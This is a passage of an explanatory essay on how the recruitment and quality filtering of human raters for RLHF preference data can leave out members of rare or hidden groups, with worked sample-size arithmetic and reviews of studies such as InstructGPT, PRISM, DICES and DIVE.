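# Sampling human raters so that harms to rare groups appear in preference data

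## What raters do in AI development, and what it means to sample them

A rater is a person who judges or compares the outputs of an AI model. The literature also calls raters annotators, labelers and crowdworkers. Companies that build chatbots and other language models (programs that learn from large bodies of text to produce more of it) pay raters for judgments used to train and test those models. There are always far fewer raters than users, so a company that uses raters is relying on a sample, even if no one deliberately selected it.

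A group that makes up one in two hundred users may well have no members among the raters. If a certain kind of answer mostly harms that group, the company's records may contain almost no evidence of the harm. Survey statisticians faced this problem long before chatbots existed, when they studied people with uncommon illnesses, small immigrant communities and people with good reason to hide. They developed methods for finding such people and for correcting the numbers afterwards. Whether those methods help with raters depends on how raters' judgments influence the model and what the developer wants the judgments for.

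### From a choice between responses to a changed model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical score, and shifts toward whatever earned higher scores. For many tasks, nobody can write down a rule for producing the score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, had a person compare short stretches of a system's behavior and inferred the score from the person's choices. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, later used the method to turn its text-predicting model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the procedure in enough detail to trace a single judgment through it. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement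 Learning from Human Feedback*, which has revisions running into late 2026, still treats this procedure as the canonical recipe.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. They first wrote example answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then worked as raters, each ranking between four and nine candidate responses to one prompt at a time. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains thirty-six. Each pair makes one record, which consists of the prompt, the response the rater preferred, and the response the rater passed over. These records are called preference data.

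From the preference data OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link between scores and choices. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of responses A and B to the same prompt, the chance that a rater prefers A is a logistic function of the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

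If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten to every score would not change these chances. Training adjusts the reward model until the chances it assigns fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible.

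Raters take no part in the last stage. The main model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty if the main model changes too much from its starting point. For InstructGPT, this stage used 31,000 prompts with no human judgments. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the pairs, but they start from the same records.

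As Lambert points out, the chosen response need only be better than the alternatives, and all the responses may be wrong. If two candidate responses both contain a remark that hurts members of some group, a group member can pick either one, and the preference record won't show the harm. Sampling group members can therefore reveal such harm only if some of the responses they compare are free of it.

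The score also doesn't record why the rater chose one response over another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, treats the reward model as a proxy whose single number stands for whatever aspects of a response the rater used. Raters form their preferences under instructions, in a cultural context and often in a hurry, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that two reasonable raters may disagree. Whose judgments the model learns depends on whom the developer asked. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) states formally that a single reward function fitted to comparisons from a population of users reflects the preferences of that population. OpenAI's raters were not sampled from its users, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure fitted the model to "the stated preferences of a specific group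 of people", mostly the raters and the researchers themselves.

Human raters no longer supply all preference data. Language models can also make the comparisons, and they are much cheaper. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes over ten, and that of one AI comparison at less than a cent. The mix of human and AI feedback used for the latest models is not public, but Lambert thinks AI has not completely replaced people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but low in bias, while AI-generated data are low in noise but more biased. Human data are not low in bias for a group with no members among the raters, because the group's absence is itself a bias, and collecting more ratings from the same people will not reduce it.

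### Evaluation panels

An evaluation panel is a set of raters whose judgments are used to test or rank models, not to train them. The task can look identical to a training task, since the industry uses the same side-by-side format for both. For example, OpenAI's raters preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, a result that measured the model without changing it. A developer can therefore assemble a panel after training has finished, recruit different people from those who rated for training, and break the results down by group without retraining the model.

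New raters can still come from the same population as the original ones. OpenAI recruited a separate set of raters who had produced no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original raters, but both sets came from the same vendors. The result is decent evidence that the model had not merely been fitted to 40 individuals, but very little evidence about kinds of people missing from both sets. Raters also ticked boxes for outputs that gave harmful advice or denigrated a protected class, but Ouyang and colleagues found such ticks too infrequent to show a statistically significant difference between models.

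### Populations, frames and people who are hard to find

The population is everyone the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. For a chatbot the obvious choice is its users, although a model can also affect people who never use it. A sampling frame is the list or procedure from which the researcher draws the sample, such as an electoral register or a machine that dials random telephone numbers. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. The chances need not be equal, because a researcher who knows them can correct for them afterwards. This is why a presentation on rare populations from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes statistical inference as valid for probability samples but not for samples of volunteers.

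OpenAI recruited raters through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a firm that supplies rating work, and kept those who did well on a screening test. These raters were volunteers in the sense that they chose to sign up, like the members of an opt-in panel, which is a pool of people who sign up for paid studies or rating tasks. Nobody knows what chance a given chatbot user had of ending up in such a panel.

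A rare group makes up a small share of the population. *Sampling Rare Populations* (Kalton and Anderson, 1986), a review of methods mainly for health surveys, uses "small" for shares from a tenth down to a thousandth or less. Kalton and Anderson first ask whether a rare group has an adequate sampling frame of its own, such as a list of its members. Licensed airline pilots do, because a licensing authority keeps a register, and researchers can sample from it by ordinary means however few pilots there are. Other rare groups lack such a frame. *Conducting Respondent-Driven Sampling with Ethnic Minority Populations* (Leonard, 2025) gives Burmese refugees in the United States and Korean Americans as examples of rare ethnic populations, and says ethnic minorities appear so little in surveys partly because frames are missing.

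Hidden populations, such as people who inject drugs, add a further difficulty. Heckathorn (1997), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, defined a population as hidden when it both lacks a sampling frame and has members who may find it threatening to acknowledge their membership publicly. A researcher who dialed every telephone number in a city would still miss many people who inject drugs, because some would refuse to take part and others would not answer honestly. The National Academies' *Improving Health Research on Small Populations* (2018), the proceedings of a workshop, says that probability methods may not work for very rare or sensitive populations, and that researchers then use other kinds of sample instead.

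A response causes concentrated harm when the harm falls mostly on one group and is slight or absent for everyone else. This differs from rarity, which describes the group itself. Tips for cutting calories, for example, are ordinary advice for most people but can be dangerous for someone recovering from anorexia. Many people who would recognize the danger don't disclose their condition, so concentrated harm can easily fall on a hidden population. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues suggested that developers may want to give more weight to the preferences of raters from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group, but they took the idea no further.

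### Detection, estimation and influence

An invented case makes the arithmetic visible. Some group amounts to 0.5% of a chatbot's users. Within the group, 40% find a certain kind of response harmful, and among everyone else 5% do. Across all users the share who find it harmful is

$$0.005 \times 0.40 + 0.995 \times 0.05 = 0.05175,$$

or just under 5.2%. If the group were no different from other people, the figure would be 5%. To measure the overall share with a margin of error as narrow as that gap, a developer would need something like 60,000 randomly chosen raters, and even then the result would not reveal whom the response harms. Of all the raters who objected, fewer than four in a hundred would belong to the group.

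Lambert lists as an open question in the field how many people, at minimum, it takes to represent a given population suitably. For a rare group, the answer depends on which of three jobs its members do as raters, and a sample large enough for one job may be useless for another.

Detection means that at least one person notices the harm, and it takes very few people. If each member independently has a 40% chance of finding the response harmful, the chance that at least one of $n$ members does so is $1 - 0.6^n$, which passes 95% at six members. The six need not be typical of the group, and it is better if they differ from one another, since different members may know of different harms. They do have to see a response of the relevant kind and have some way to report what is wrong with it beyond picking the other one. The developer also has to know that they belong to the group, or their objections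 will be indistinguishable from those of the 5%.

Estimation means finding out how common and how severe the harm is within the group. Kalton and Anderson distinguish some quantities that are easy to confuse: the size of the rare population, the average of some measure within it, and the average of that measure over the total population, with every non-member counted as zero. In the running case, the group's objections average 40% among its members and 0.2% over all users. A developer who wants to estimate the 40% has to sample the group as a separate population, preferably with known chances of selection, because half a dozen articulate volunteers may be much angrier or calmer than the rest of the group.

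How many members this takes follows from the margin of error. For a simple random sample of $n$ people, the 95% margin $m$ around a proportion $p$ is approximately

$$m = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{m^2}.$$

Because $p$ is not known in advance, the cautious choice is $p = 0.5$, where $p(1-p)$ is largest. With a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives $n = 3.84 \times 0.25 / 0.01$, or about 96. An observed 40% would then indicate a true value between about 30% and 50%. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples $n$ to about 384. Showing only that the group differs from other users takes far fewer members. If the group's true rate were the same 5% as other users', four or more objections among ten randomly chosen members would turn up about once in a thousand tries.

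The 96 raters have to be independent. Members who come from one clinic, or who recruited one another, tend to resemble each other, so each adds less information than an independently sampled member would. The design effect measures this loss as the variance of an estimate under the actual design divided by its variance under simple random sampling of the same size. Dividing the number of raters by the design effect gives the effective sample size, so with a design effect of 2, the target of 96 requires 192 people. One member judging 96 responses doesn't meet the target either, because those judgments measure only that person's views.

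A group of raters has influence when its judgments change the trained model, and no number of raters guarantees that. An evaluation panel, for example, can estimate a harm precisely without changing the model. To have influence, the group's judgments must enter the preference data on pairs where the harmful kind of response competes with a better one. They must also be numerous enough, or carry enough weight, to shift scores that usually combine all raters' judgments. Chance plays a large part in whether this happens. To save money, OpenAI had a single rater judge most of the InstructGPT comparisons, so a member of a small group might never have seen the pair that mattered, and there was usually no second judgment to reveal a disagreement.

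### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, finds three different reasons in the literature why a developer should defer to raters. They are mostly unstated, and each implies a different way of choosing the raters.

On the extension account, raters stand in for the system's designers and apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. A developer should therefore choose raters who would decide as the designers would, and may drop those who diverge. Coyne reads the InstructGPT work mainly this way, noting that OpenAI scored applicants on their agreement with the researchers and used 75% as a soft cutoff. Under this account the absence of a rare group is no defect, and Coyne calls worries about representation "simply misplaced". The account gives a reason to include the group only if the designers themselves want to track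 what really harms people, in which case they should pick raters who are good at tracking it. Otherwise the filter puts the group's members at a disadvantage, because a member who objects to the response in the running case disagrees with 95% of other users, and a test of agreement can't distinguish that objection from carelessness.

On the evidence account, raters tell the designers something the designers do not know. Coyne distinguishes two kinds of evidence. The first concerns facts, such as whether a response does damage. For this the developer needs people in a position to know, and often only those whom a harm affects can anticipate it. Coyne concludes that diversity matters here but proportional representation does not, which closely fits detection. The second kind concerns what a community believes or prefers, and the default is a sample that mirrors the community. Estimation needs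 this kind of sample, with the rare group as the community.

On the authority account, raters have the authority to decide how the system should behave, whether or not they are right. They form what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". Their authority depends on random, representative selection and on the developer's consent to be bound by their decisions. A developer cannot coherently combine this with the extension account, because screening raters for agreement removes the independence their authority depends on.

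A group that makes up 0.5% of users gains the least under the authority account, even though that account sounds the most favorable to minorities. A perfectly representative body of 1,000 raters would include about five members of the group, and the other 995 could outvote them on every question. Coyne mentions the view that small minorities should hold some influence even where their numbers would not entitle them to it, but that requires a further argument about fairness, because random selection alone does not justify it. The evidence account does not require this argument. Including 96 group members among the 1,000 yields better information about the group, and the developer can still scale their answers back to 0.5% when computing a figure for all users. But if those 96 also vote on how the model should behave, the developer has to explain why they hold nearly twenty times their share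 of the votes.

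## How raters are recruited today, and how many members of a rare group that yields

Labs or their vendors hire some raters, while others join a research panel, sell professional expertise through a marketplace, or give their opinions as users. None of these channels draws a probability sample of a chatbot's users. Each has its own entry conditions, such as country, language, education or free time, and these determine which rare groups can appear among the raters.

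### Recruitment channels

Labs still pay people to read and rate answers. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked documents, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to rate ChatGPT's replies to real users' prompts. A contractor reads the prompt, summarizes what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques several candidate responses. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

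ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, so a group that makes up 0.5% of them has about 4.5 million members, and some of their conversations presumably reach the contractors. But the contractors judge the replies, and they have to guess how a reply would affect the person who asked. OpenAI tries to strip personal information from the prompts before contractors see them, which protects users but may also remove the detail a contractor would need to understand why a reply was dangerous.

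Vendors supply many of the raters. Scale AI supplied those for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public preference dataset from the chip maker Nvidia, and set their pay by project, skills and the regional cost of living. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), used more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), Zhang, Milli and colleagues hired 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a labeling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour depending on education and country. Their dataset, Community Alignment, is unusually broad, with two-thirds of its comparisons in languages other than English. But the study ran only in English, French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, so an Indian who reads only Tamil could not take part.

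Earlier projects relied more on open marketplaces for small online tasks, above all Amazon's Mechanical Turk. For Anthropic's first large preference dataset, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) invited only US workers who held the platform's "master" qualification. They had also tried the general and international workforces but thought their work was worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. From the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, they then kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. Output was almost as concentrated in another Anthropic project, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), where about 50 of the 324 US raters made some 80% of the attempts to provoke harmful answers.

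Payment methods can exclude whole countries. According to *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (2018), Americans and Indians made up over 80% of Mechanical Turk's workers, probably because people elsewhere could receive their pay only as Amazon gift cards.

Developers vary widely in how much they disclose about such raters. Google published tables of rater demographics with *LaMDA* (2022), an early chatbot model, and acknowledged that its raters might not reflect its users. People aged 25 to 34, for instance, were overrepresented. The paper suggested broader recruiting or "some type of statistical estimation" as remedies. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) collected no demographics from its raters and instead repeated a 2018 study's figures for Mechanical Turk as a whole.

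Opt-in panels give researchers more control over who takes part. PRISM, a preference dataset that Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a panel for paid online studies. For a survey that accompanied Zhang and colleagues' dataset, the polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the same five countries. YouGov matched each national sample to the population on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. HUMAINE, a human evaluation of language models, likewise divides its panel into demographic strata. This kind of matching ensures representation only for the categories it uses. People with a particular health condition or from a small religious community have no quota, so their share of the panel depends on who signed up.

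Experts now do much of the rating. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes platforms such as Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1, which recruit programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists for companies like OpenAI and Meta, at rates that reach $150 an hour or more. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also found a shift toward experts when it compared rating tasks in papers on language technology from 2018–2021 with those from 2022–2025. The share of tasks that used crowdsourcing fell from 46.7% to 25.0%, while the share whose raters had specialized knowledge rose from 19.2% to 37.2%. Cheap AI feedback probably contributes to this shift, since it can take over comparisons that used to go to general raters.

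This shift is mostly bad for the representation of a rare group. Credential requirements exclude members who lack them, and expert pools for a given task tend to be small. A lawyer or programmer may belong to the group, but nobody hired them for that reason, and possibly nobody knows they belong to it.

Public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena rank models by the votes of visitors, who type a prompt and choose between the answers of two unnamed models. Almost anyone can vote, but these sites tend to attract people who like comparing AI models. Chatbots also collect ratings from ordinary users, for example through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This is the only channel likely to include large numbers of people from a group of 0.5%. But a click doesn't record the person's reason or whether they belong to the group, so in the running case the group's objections couldn't be separated from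 the overall 5.2%.

### Expected members and the chance of none

Suppose, generously, that a pool is a random sample of users. If it has $n$ raters and the group's share of users is $p$, the expected number of members and the chance that there are none at all are

$$E = np, \qquad P(\text{none}) = (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.005$, a pool of about 40 raters, like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, would contain 0.2 members of the group on average, with an 82% chance of containing none. The table applies the formulas to three later pools, using the counts that Zhang and colleagues compiled.

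| Pool | Raters | Balanced on age, gender and ethnicity | Raters per prompt | Median comparisons per rater | Expected members at 0.5% | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless data (2022) | 115 | No | 1 | Unknown | 0.6 | 56% |
| PRISM | 1,500 | US and UK subsets only (473 raters) | 1 | 19 | 7.5 | 0.05% |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | Subsets in five countries (2,215 raters) | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | 67 | 18 | Below one in a million |

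The figure of 115 for Anthropic is too low because it covers only the "general" workers in Bai and colleagues' demographic table, which lists another 28 "select" workers in a separate column. With all 143 people, the chance of including no member of the group falls to 49%. But a head count overstates the variety in these data, because a few people did most of the work. Among 20 random users, the chance of including no member is 90%. If one of those 20 did belong to the group, thousands of comparisons would reflect a single member's views.

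The same demographic table shows that small categories can disappear when a pool shrinks. The general workers included two people who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, one as Middle Eastern or North African, one as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and one as non-binary. The 28 select workers included nobody from these categories. Chance alone could easily produce such gaps in a group that small, so they need not reflect bias in the selection.

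With about 600 random raters, the chance of recruiting no members of the group falls below 5%. But detecting harm requires more than one member, and a developer needs about 2,100 random raters for a 95% chance of recruiting at least six. PRISM's 1,500 raters would include at least six about three times in four.

Estimation is far more expensive. The previous section put the target for a margin of 10 percentage points at 96 members, and reaching it by proportional sampling takes

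$$n = \frac{96}{0.005} = 19{,}200$$

raters. That is the size at which the expected number is 96, so the actual number would fall short nearly half the time, and a developer who wanted to be 95% sure would need about 22,600. Community Alignment's 18 expected members would give a margin of roughly 23 points. Even YouGov's 15,000 respondents would include only about 75, assuming that the group makes up 0.5% of the population in each of the five countries. Each respondent saw 20 of the survey's 60 prompts, so any one prompt would have reached about 25 members.

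All of these numbers are probably too high, because real pools are not random samples of users. If members of the group were half as likely as other people to sign up, Community Alignment would have nine of them instead of 18. If they mostly spoke a language that the study did not use, it might have none, however large it was. A group can also be over-represented, for example when a condition that keeps people at home makes online rating work attractive. A developer who has not asked raters about membership can't tell whether the pool has too few members of the group or too many.

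### How few prompts the members see

Including group members in the pool helps little if they never see the harmful response. When each prompt has one rater, members see about one prompt in 200. In PRISM, 7.5 members with 19 comparisons each would account for around 140 of the 27,172 comparisons, spread across all the subjects that people raised.

Suppose the kind of response in the running case appears in 1% of PRISM's comparisons, or about 272. Members of the group would judge one or two of these and raise about 0.5 objections on average, while other raters would raise around 13. A developer who read every objection would therefore probably find none from the group.

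Even with ten random raters, a prompt has only a 4.9% chance of reaching at least one member of the group. Across Community Alignment's 2,582 prompts with ten raters, that works out to about 126 prompts judged by a member and only about three judged by two. Zhang and colleagues included this overlap so that researchers could study how preferences vary on a single prompt, and it works well for large groups such as men and women or the old and the young. A developer would need about 600 raters on a particular prompt to have a 95% chance that at least one is a member. Routing relevant prompts to known members is much cheaper, but the developer has to know which prompts are relevant and who the members are.

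### How agreement checks remove dissenting raters

A member of a rare group who gets into the pool may still have their ratings discarded. Some raters click through tasks without reading, so developers check the quality of the work. In the usual procedure, which Bai and colleagues describe, researchers label a small set of "golden" items themselves, mix them into the raters' tasks, and compare each rater's answers with the researchers' and with other raters'. Raters then have a reason to match the answers they think the researchers gave.

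Bai and colleagues did not filter their raters this way, and their experience suggests that low agreement doesn't always mean poor work. Their raters agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. When raters reviewed one another's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, although their work was no worse.

Other projects set a pass mark. For *MultiProSE* (2025), an Arabic dataset on propaganda, sentiment and emotion, raters had to score above 70% on test items that one of the researchers had labeled, and the team later discarded work that scored below 70% on hidden test items. OpenAI similarly used a soft cutoff of 75% agreement for InstructGPT.

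Whether such a test removes a member of a rare group depends on its items. Suppose a member who finds the response in the running case harmful takes a 20-item test. If six items contain such a response, with "harmless" as the official answer, the member scores only 70% even with every other answer correct, which fails both of these standards. If only one item contains it, the same person scores 95% and passes. Agreement tests are therefore most likely to remove dissenters from datasets about the subject they dissent on, such as ratings of offensiveness or safety.

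The choice of reference items can reduce the problem. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026) used items that were highly likely to be inappropriate, and considered the work in a language satisfactory if the raters flagged more than 95% of them. This catches raters who miss problems that nearly everyone sees, without penalizing those who see additional ones. However, the project also had a third rater reconcile disagreements, and it replaced items on which the two raters' judgments were irreconcilable. An item that harms only one group could well be discarded this way.

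Retraining raters can also remove dissent, even if nobody is dismissed. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a dataset of opinions on the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh, required raters to reach a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.65. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. All 14 raters passed, but anyone whose agreement later dropped had to stop, retrain on the ambiguous cases and qualify again. This teaches raters to settle those cases in the same way. The team kept the initial labels of every disputed item, so a later researcher can recover the disagreement.

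Some filters work on individual ratings. *HelpSteer3-Preference* collected three to five ratings for each comparison and kept the three that agreed most. If four raters prefer one response and a member of the rare group prefers the other, this filter drops the member's rating. If a comparison had only three ratings and they lay too far apart, the team dropped the whole comparison, reasoning that the task might be "overly subjective" or that raters might have missed something important. It also dropped any comparison for which even one rater had marked neither response as valid. If a member of the group had marked neither as valid because both seemed harmful, the team would have dropped the comparison, and the dataset would have lost that evidence of harm.

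The best direct evidence on what such filters do comes from Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They needed datasets in which many people had judged the same items and someone had already identified the spammers, meaning raters who did not do the task properly. Two of the 22 datasets they considered qualified. One was DICES-350, in which 123 raters judged the safety of 350 chatbot conversations; its creators had marked 19 of the raters as spammers. The other was a survey of 207 Mechanical Turk workers, 40 of them spammers. The team scored every rater with three common methods, removed the lowest scorers step by step, and checked whether the raters removed were the spammers and how far the remaining answers drifted from those of the genuine raters.

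The filters did poorly. On the Mechanical Turk survey, filtering never classified raters more accurately than keeping everyone. On DICES-350, two of the three methods beat that baseline, but only when they removed less than 10% of raters, and they did best when they removed 2% to 4%. When they removed more than about 5%, all the methods moved the average answers away from those of the genuine raters.

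This happens because the filters are designed to catch spammers who answer at random and therefore disagree with everyone. But most of the real spammers gave answers that resembled other raters', and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer. A rater who marks every conversation "safe" passes because they agree with the majority most of the time, while a careful rater with an unusual view fails.

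Fleisig and colleagues recommend removing fewer than 5% of raters on the basis of their answers. This is sensible for preserving the overall spread of opinion, but it does little to protect a group that makes up 0.5% of raters. Five percent of a 1,500-person pool is 75 people, ten times the expected number of group members, so even a filter that stays under the limit could remove all of them. Their measures of distortion would barely change. In the running case, losing the whole group moves the share of raters who object from 5.2% to 5%. The recommendation is also based on only two datasets, and the spammer labels depend on other people's judgments.

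A filter can work better if it takes each rater's group into account. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) built NUTMEG, a statistical model that estimates a separate correct answer for each group and measures raters' reliability against their own group. They tested it on 150 simulated raters, a fifth of them in a minority, who labeled 500 items with five ratings per item. As the minority disagreed with the majority on more items, majority voting and four standard statistical methods got more of the minority's answers wrong, while NUTMEG recovered most of those answers. Its reliability scores also correlated more closely with the simulated raters' true reliability (0.81) than those of a widely used older method (0.58). Ivey and colleagues warn that the older approach can make good raters who systematically disagree look like bad ones.

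NUTMEG was less accurate for the simulated minority than for the majority, even though the minority supplied one rating in five, because some items had too few minority ratings to separate disagreement from error. A 0.5% group would supply only one rating in 200. The method also assumes that the developer knows each rater's group.

Quality checks are still necessary because some raters cheat, and some misstate who they are to qualify for paid work. Fleisig and colleagues suggest adding signals that don't depend on opinion, such as the time a rater spends on a task, and test questions with unambiguous answers. For a safety dataset, a test question could ask what a response recommended instead of whether it was harmful.

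### What research papers report about their raters

Readers can judge whether a pool of raters was likely to include a group only if the researchers describe the pool. Kunilovskaya and colleagues measured how often researchers do this. They searched the main conferences and one journal in natural language processing for papers from 2018 to 2025 whose titles or abstracts contained any of 34 terms such as "human evaluation". They found 1,603 papers with 2,667 rating tasks. The language model Gemini 3.1 Pro read each paper and filled in a form with 26 categories. The team had completed the same form by hand for 41 other papers, and the model matched their agreed answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people working independently matched each other (79.2%).

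Papers reported the recruitment method for 90.4% of tasks, the raters' expertise for 86.5%, and the number of items for 86.0%. They reported raters' language proficiency for only 24.0% of tasks and training for 18.7%. They reported personal characteristics other than education even less often. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the study's appendix.

| Characteristic reported | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 | All tasks |
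|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% | 6.2% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% | 13.9% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% | 39.9% |
| Political orientation | 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% |

The figure for education is misleadingly high because the model was instructed to count education as reported whenever a paper described its raters as experts. Papers did so for 855 tasks, and the model counted 1,064 tasks as reporting education. If it followed the rule consistently, only about 8% of all tasks were counted for some other reason.

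Reporting of such details has improved, but more slowly after 2022, when the field introduced a checklist that asks researchers for them. Papers that used raters to evaluate a model's output described them less fully than papers that used raters to build a dataset. Readers therefore learn least about who served on evaluation panels, where it would be easiest to add members of a rare group. Researchers kept the full spread of raters' answers as the final label in only 14 of the 2,667 tasks, although for most of the others the papers described no method for settling disagreements.

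The audit has acknowledged limits. The model can misread individual papers. The keyword search favored papers that emphasized human judgment, so the true rates across the field may be lower. Researchers may also have collected details that they didn't report. The audit covers only research papers, so it can't show what companies record about the raters behind their commercial models.

The form itself leaves a larger gap for rare groups. It has no category for ethnicity, religion, disability, health or sexuality, so a paper could report every characteristic in the table without showing whether anyone in the running group took part. However, Kunilovskaya and colleagues caution that reporting standards should not press researchers to collect sensitive personal data where this is unnecessary or unsafe, and for a hidden population it often would be.

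## Whether members of a group judge harm differently from other raters

Recruiting more members of a group changes the data only if they judge differently from the raters a developer already has. The running case assumes they do, with 40% of members objecting compared with 5% of everyone else. Researchers have looked for such gaps mainly by race, gender, age and country, because they can recruit enough people from these groups. Some studies report large gaps and others almost none, but differences in what the studies averaged over explain much of the conflict.

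### Gaps on particular conversations and images

In one exchange, a person told a chatbot "let's look for the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the person returned. Of 104 US raters, 61 called the exchange unsafe, including 36% of the 25 White raters and 70% of the 23 Black raters. Because these groups are small, the 34-point gap has a 95% margin of error of about 27 points either way. The researchers also picked out this example, so the true gap is probably smaller.

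The exchange comes from DICES, a collection of chatbot safety ratings that includes DICES-350. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) analyzed ratings from 252 people in the United States and India. The raters judged 1,340 conversations in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer, with at least 60 raters per conversation. The team used a multilevel model to estimate how strict each rater was overall, how unsafe each conversation was overall, and what group membership added beyond that.

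Neither race nor gender had a clear effect alone, but some combinations of the two did. South Asian women reported more problems than White raters, while East Asian women were an estimated 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. The paper also reports a strong effect of age, but it contradicts itself about whether older or younger raters were stricter. Homan and colleagues acknowledge that including the combinations hardly improved the model's overall predictions.

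Severity affected Indigenous raters' judgments more than White raters'. The chance that an Indigenous rater said "unsafe" rose from 20% for conversations that experts had labeled benign to 53% for those they had labeled extreme. Among White raters, it rose by only 11 points. A harm concentrated in one group would produce roughly this pattern, but the data include just ten Indigenous raters, a category that combines American Indian, Alaska Native, Mexican Indigenous and Pacific Islander people. Estimates for so few people can be very imprecise. For example, Indigenous raters without a college education seemed about three times as likely as comparable White raters to report unsafe content, but the plausible range ran from 0.8 to almost 16 times.

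The largest comparable study of images is DIVE, reported in *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025). Its 637 raters, recruited through Prolific, were spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. They scored 1,000 AI-generated images, shown with their prompts, from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful", with about 32 raters per image. The average differences between groups were small. When a Black rater and a White rater scored the same image, the probability that the Black rater's score was higher was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The corresponding probability was 0.55 for women against men and 0.503 for the youngest raters against the oldest.

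The team then asked how often a group would change the verdict on an image. They repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, as in a typical small safety test, and counted the images that the group would probably flag and the others pass. Of 450 images about bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged 24 to 28 (about 6%) that the others passed. These counts are probably too high, because each ethnic group had only about six raters per image. Every draw of five therefore reused nearly the same people, and even six raters picked at random would flag some images that the others passed.

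Five trained experts had judged the same images. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, an earlier paper on these data, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2024) reported that 25% of the images were safe according to most experts but unsafe according to the diverse raters. Much of the disagreement was over bias, whereas the experts were often stricter on violent images. These figures don't describe ordinary images, because the team deliberately chose ones on which the experts were split. Nobody recorded the experts' demographics, so the data can't separate the effect of their training from that of their backgrounds.

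DIVE's raters scored how harmful they found each image themselves and how harmful they thought others would find it, on a scale from 0 to 4. When rating harm to themselves, Black raters averaged 1.20 and White raters 0.77. When rating harm to others, they averaged 1.35 and 1.15, so the gap shrank by about half. Apparently White raters could anticipate some harm that they did not feel. A developer who asks only what "people" would find harmful will see less of the difference between groups.

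A gap in average scores can also come from how people use the scale. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, note that some raters use only the ends of a scale while others cluster around a few scores. They propose checking whether a rater gives higher scores to more severe items. A habit of choosing high numbers should raise a group's scores on nearly every item, while a concentrated harm raises them on only a few.

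### Agreement within a group and across groups

Raters disagree so much in general that a difference between two groups may be nothing special. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, offer a way to check. They measure how well a group's members agree with one another, measure how well they agree with people outside the group, and divide:

$$\text{group association index} = \frac{\text{agreement within the group}}{\text{agreement between the group and others}}$$

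Both quantities are corrected for chance agreement. An index near 1 means that members agree with each other about as much as they agree with outsiders. An index above 1 means that members share a perspective that outsiders don't, while one below 1 means that they agree with outsiders more than with each other. To test whether an index could be due to chance, the team shuffles the demographic profiles among the raters many times and counts how often the shuffled data give an index at least as extreme.

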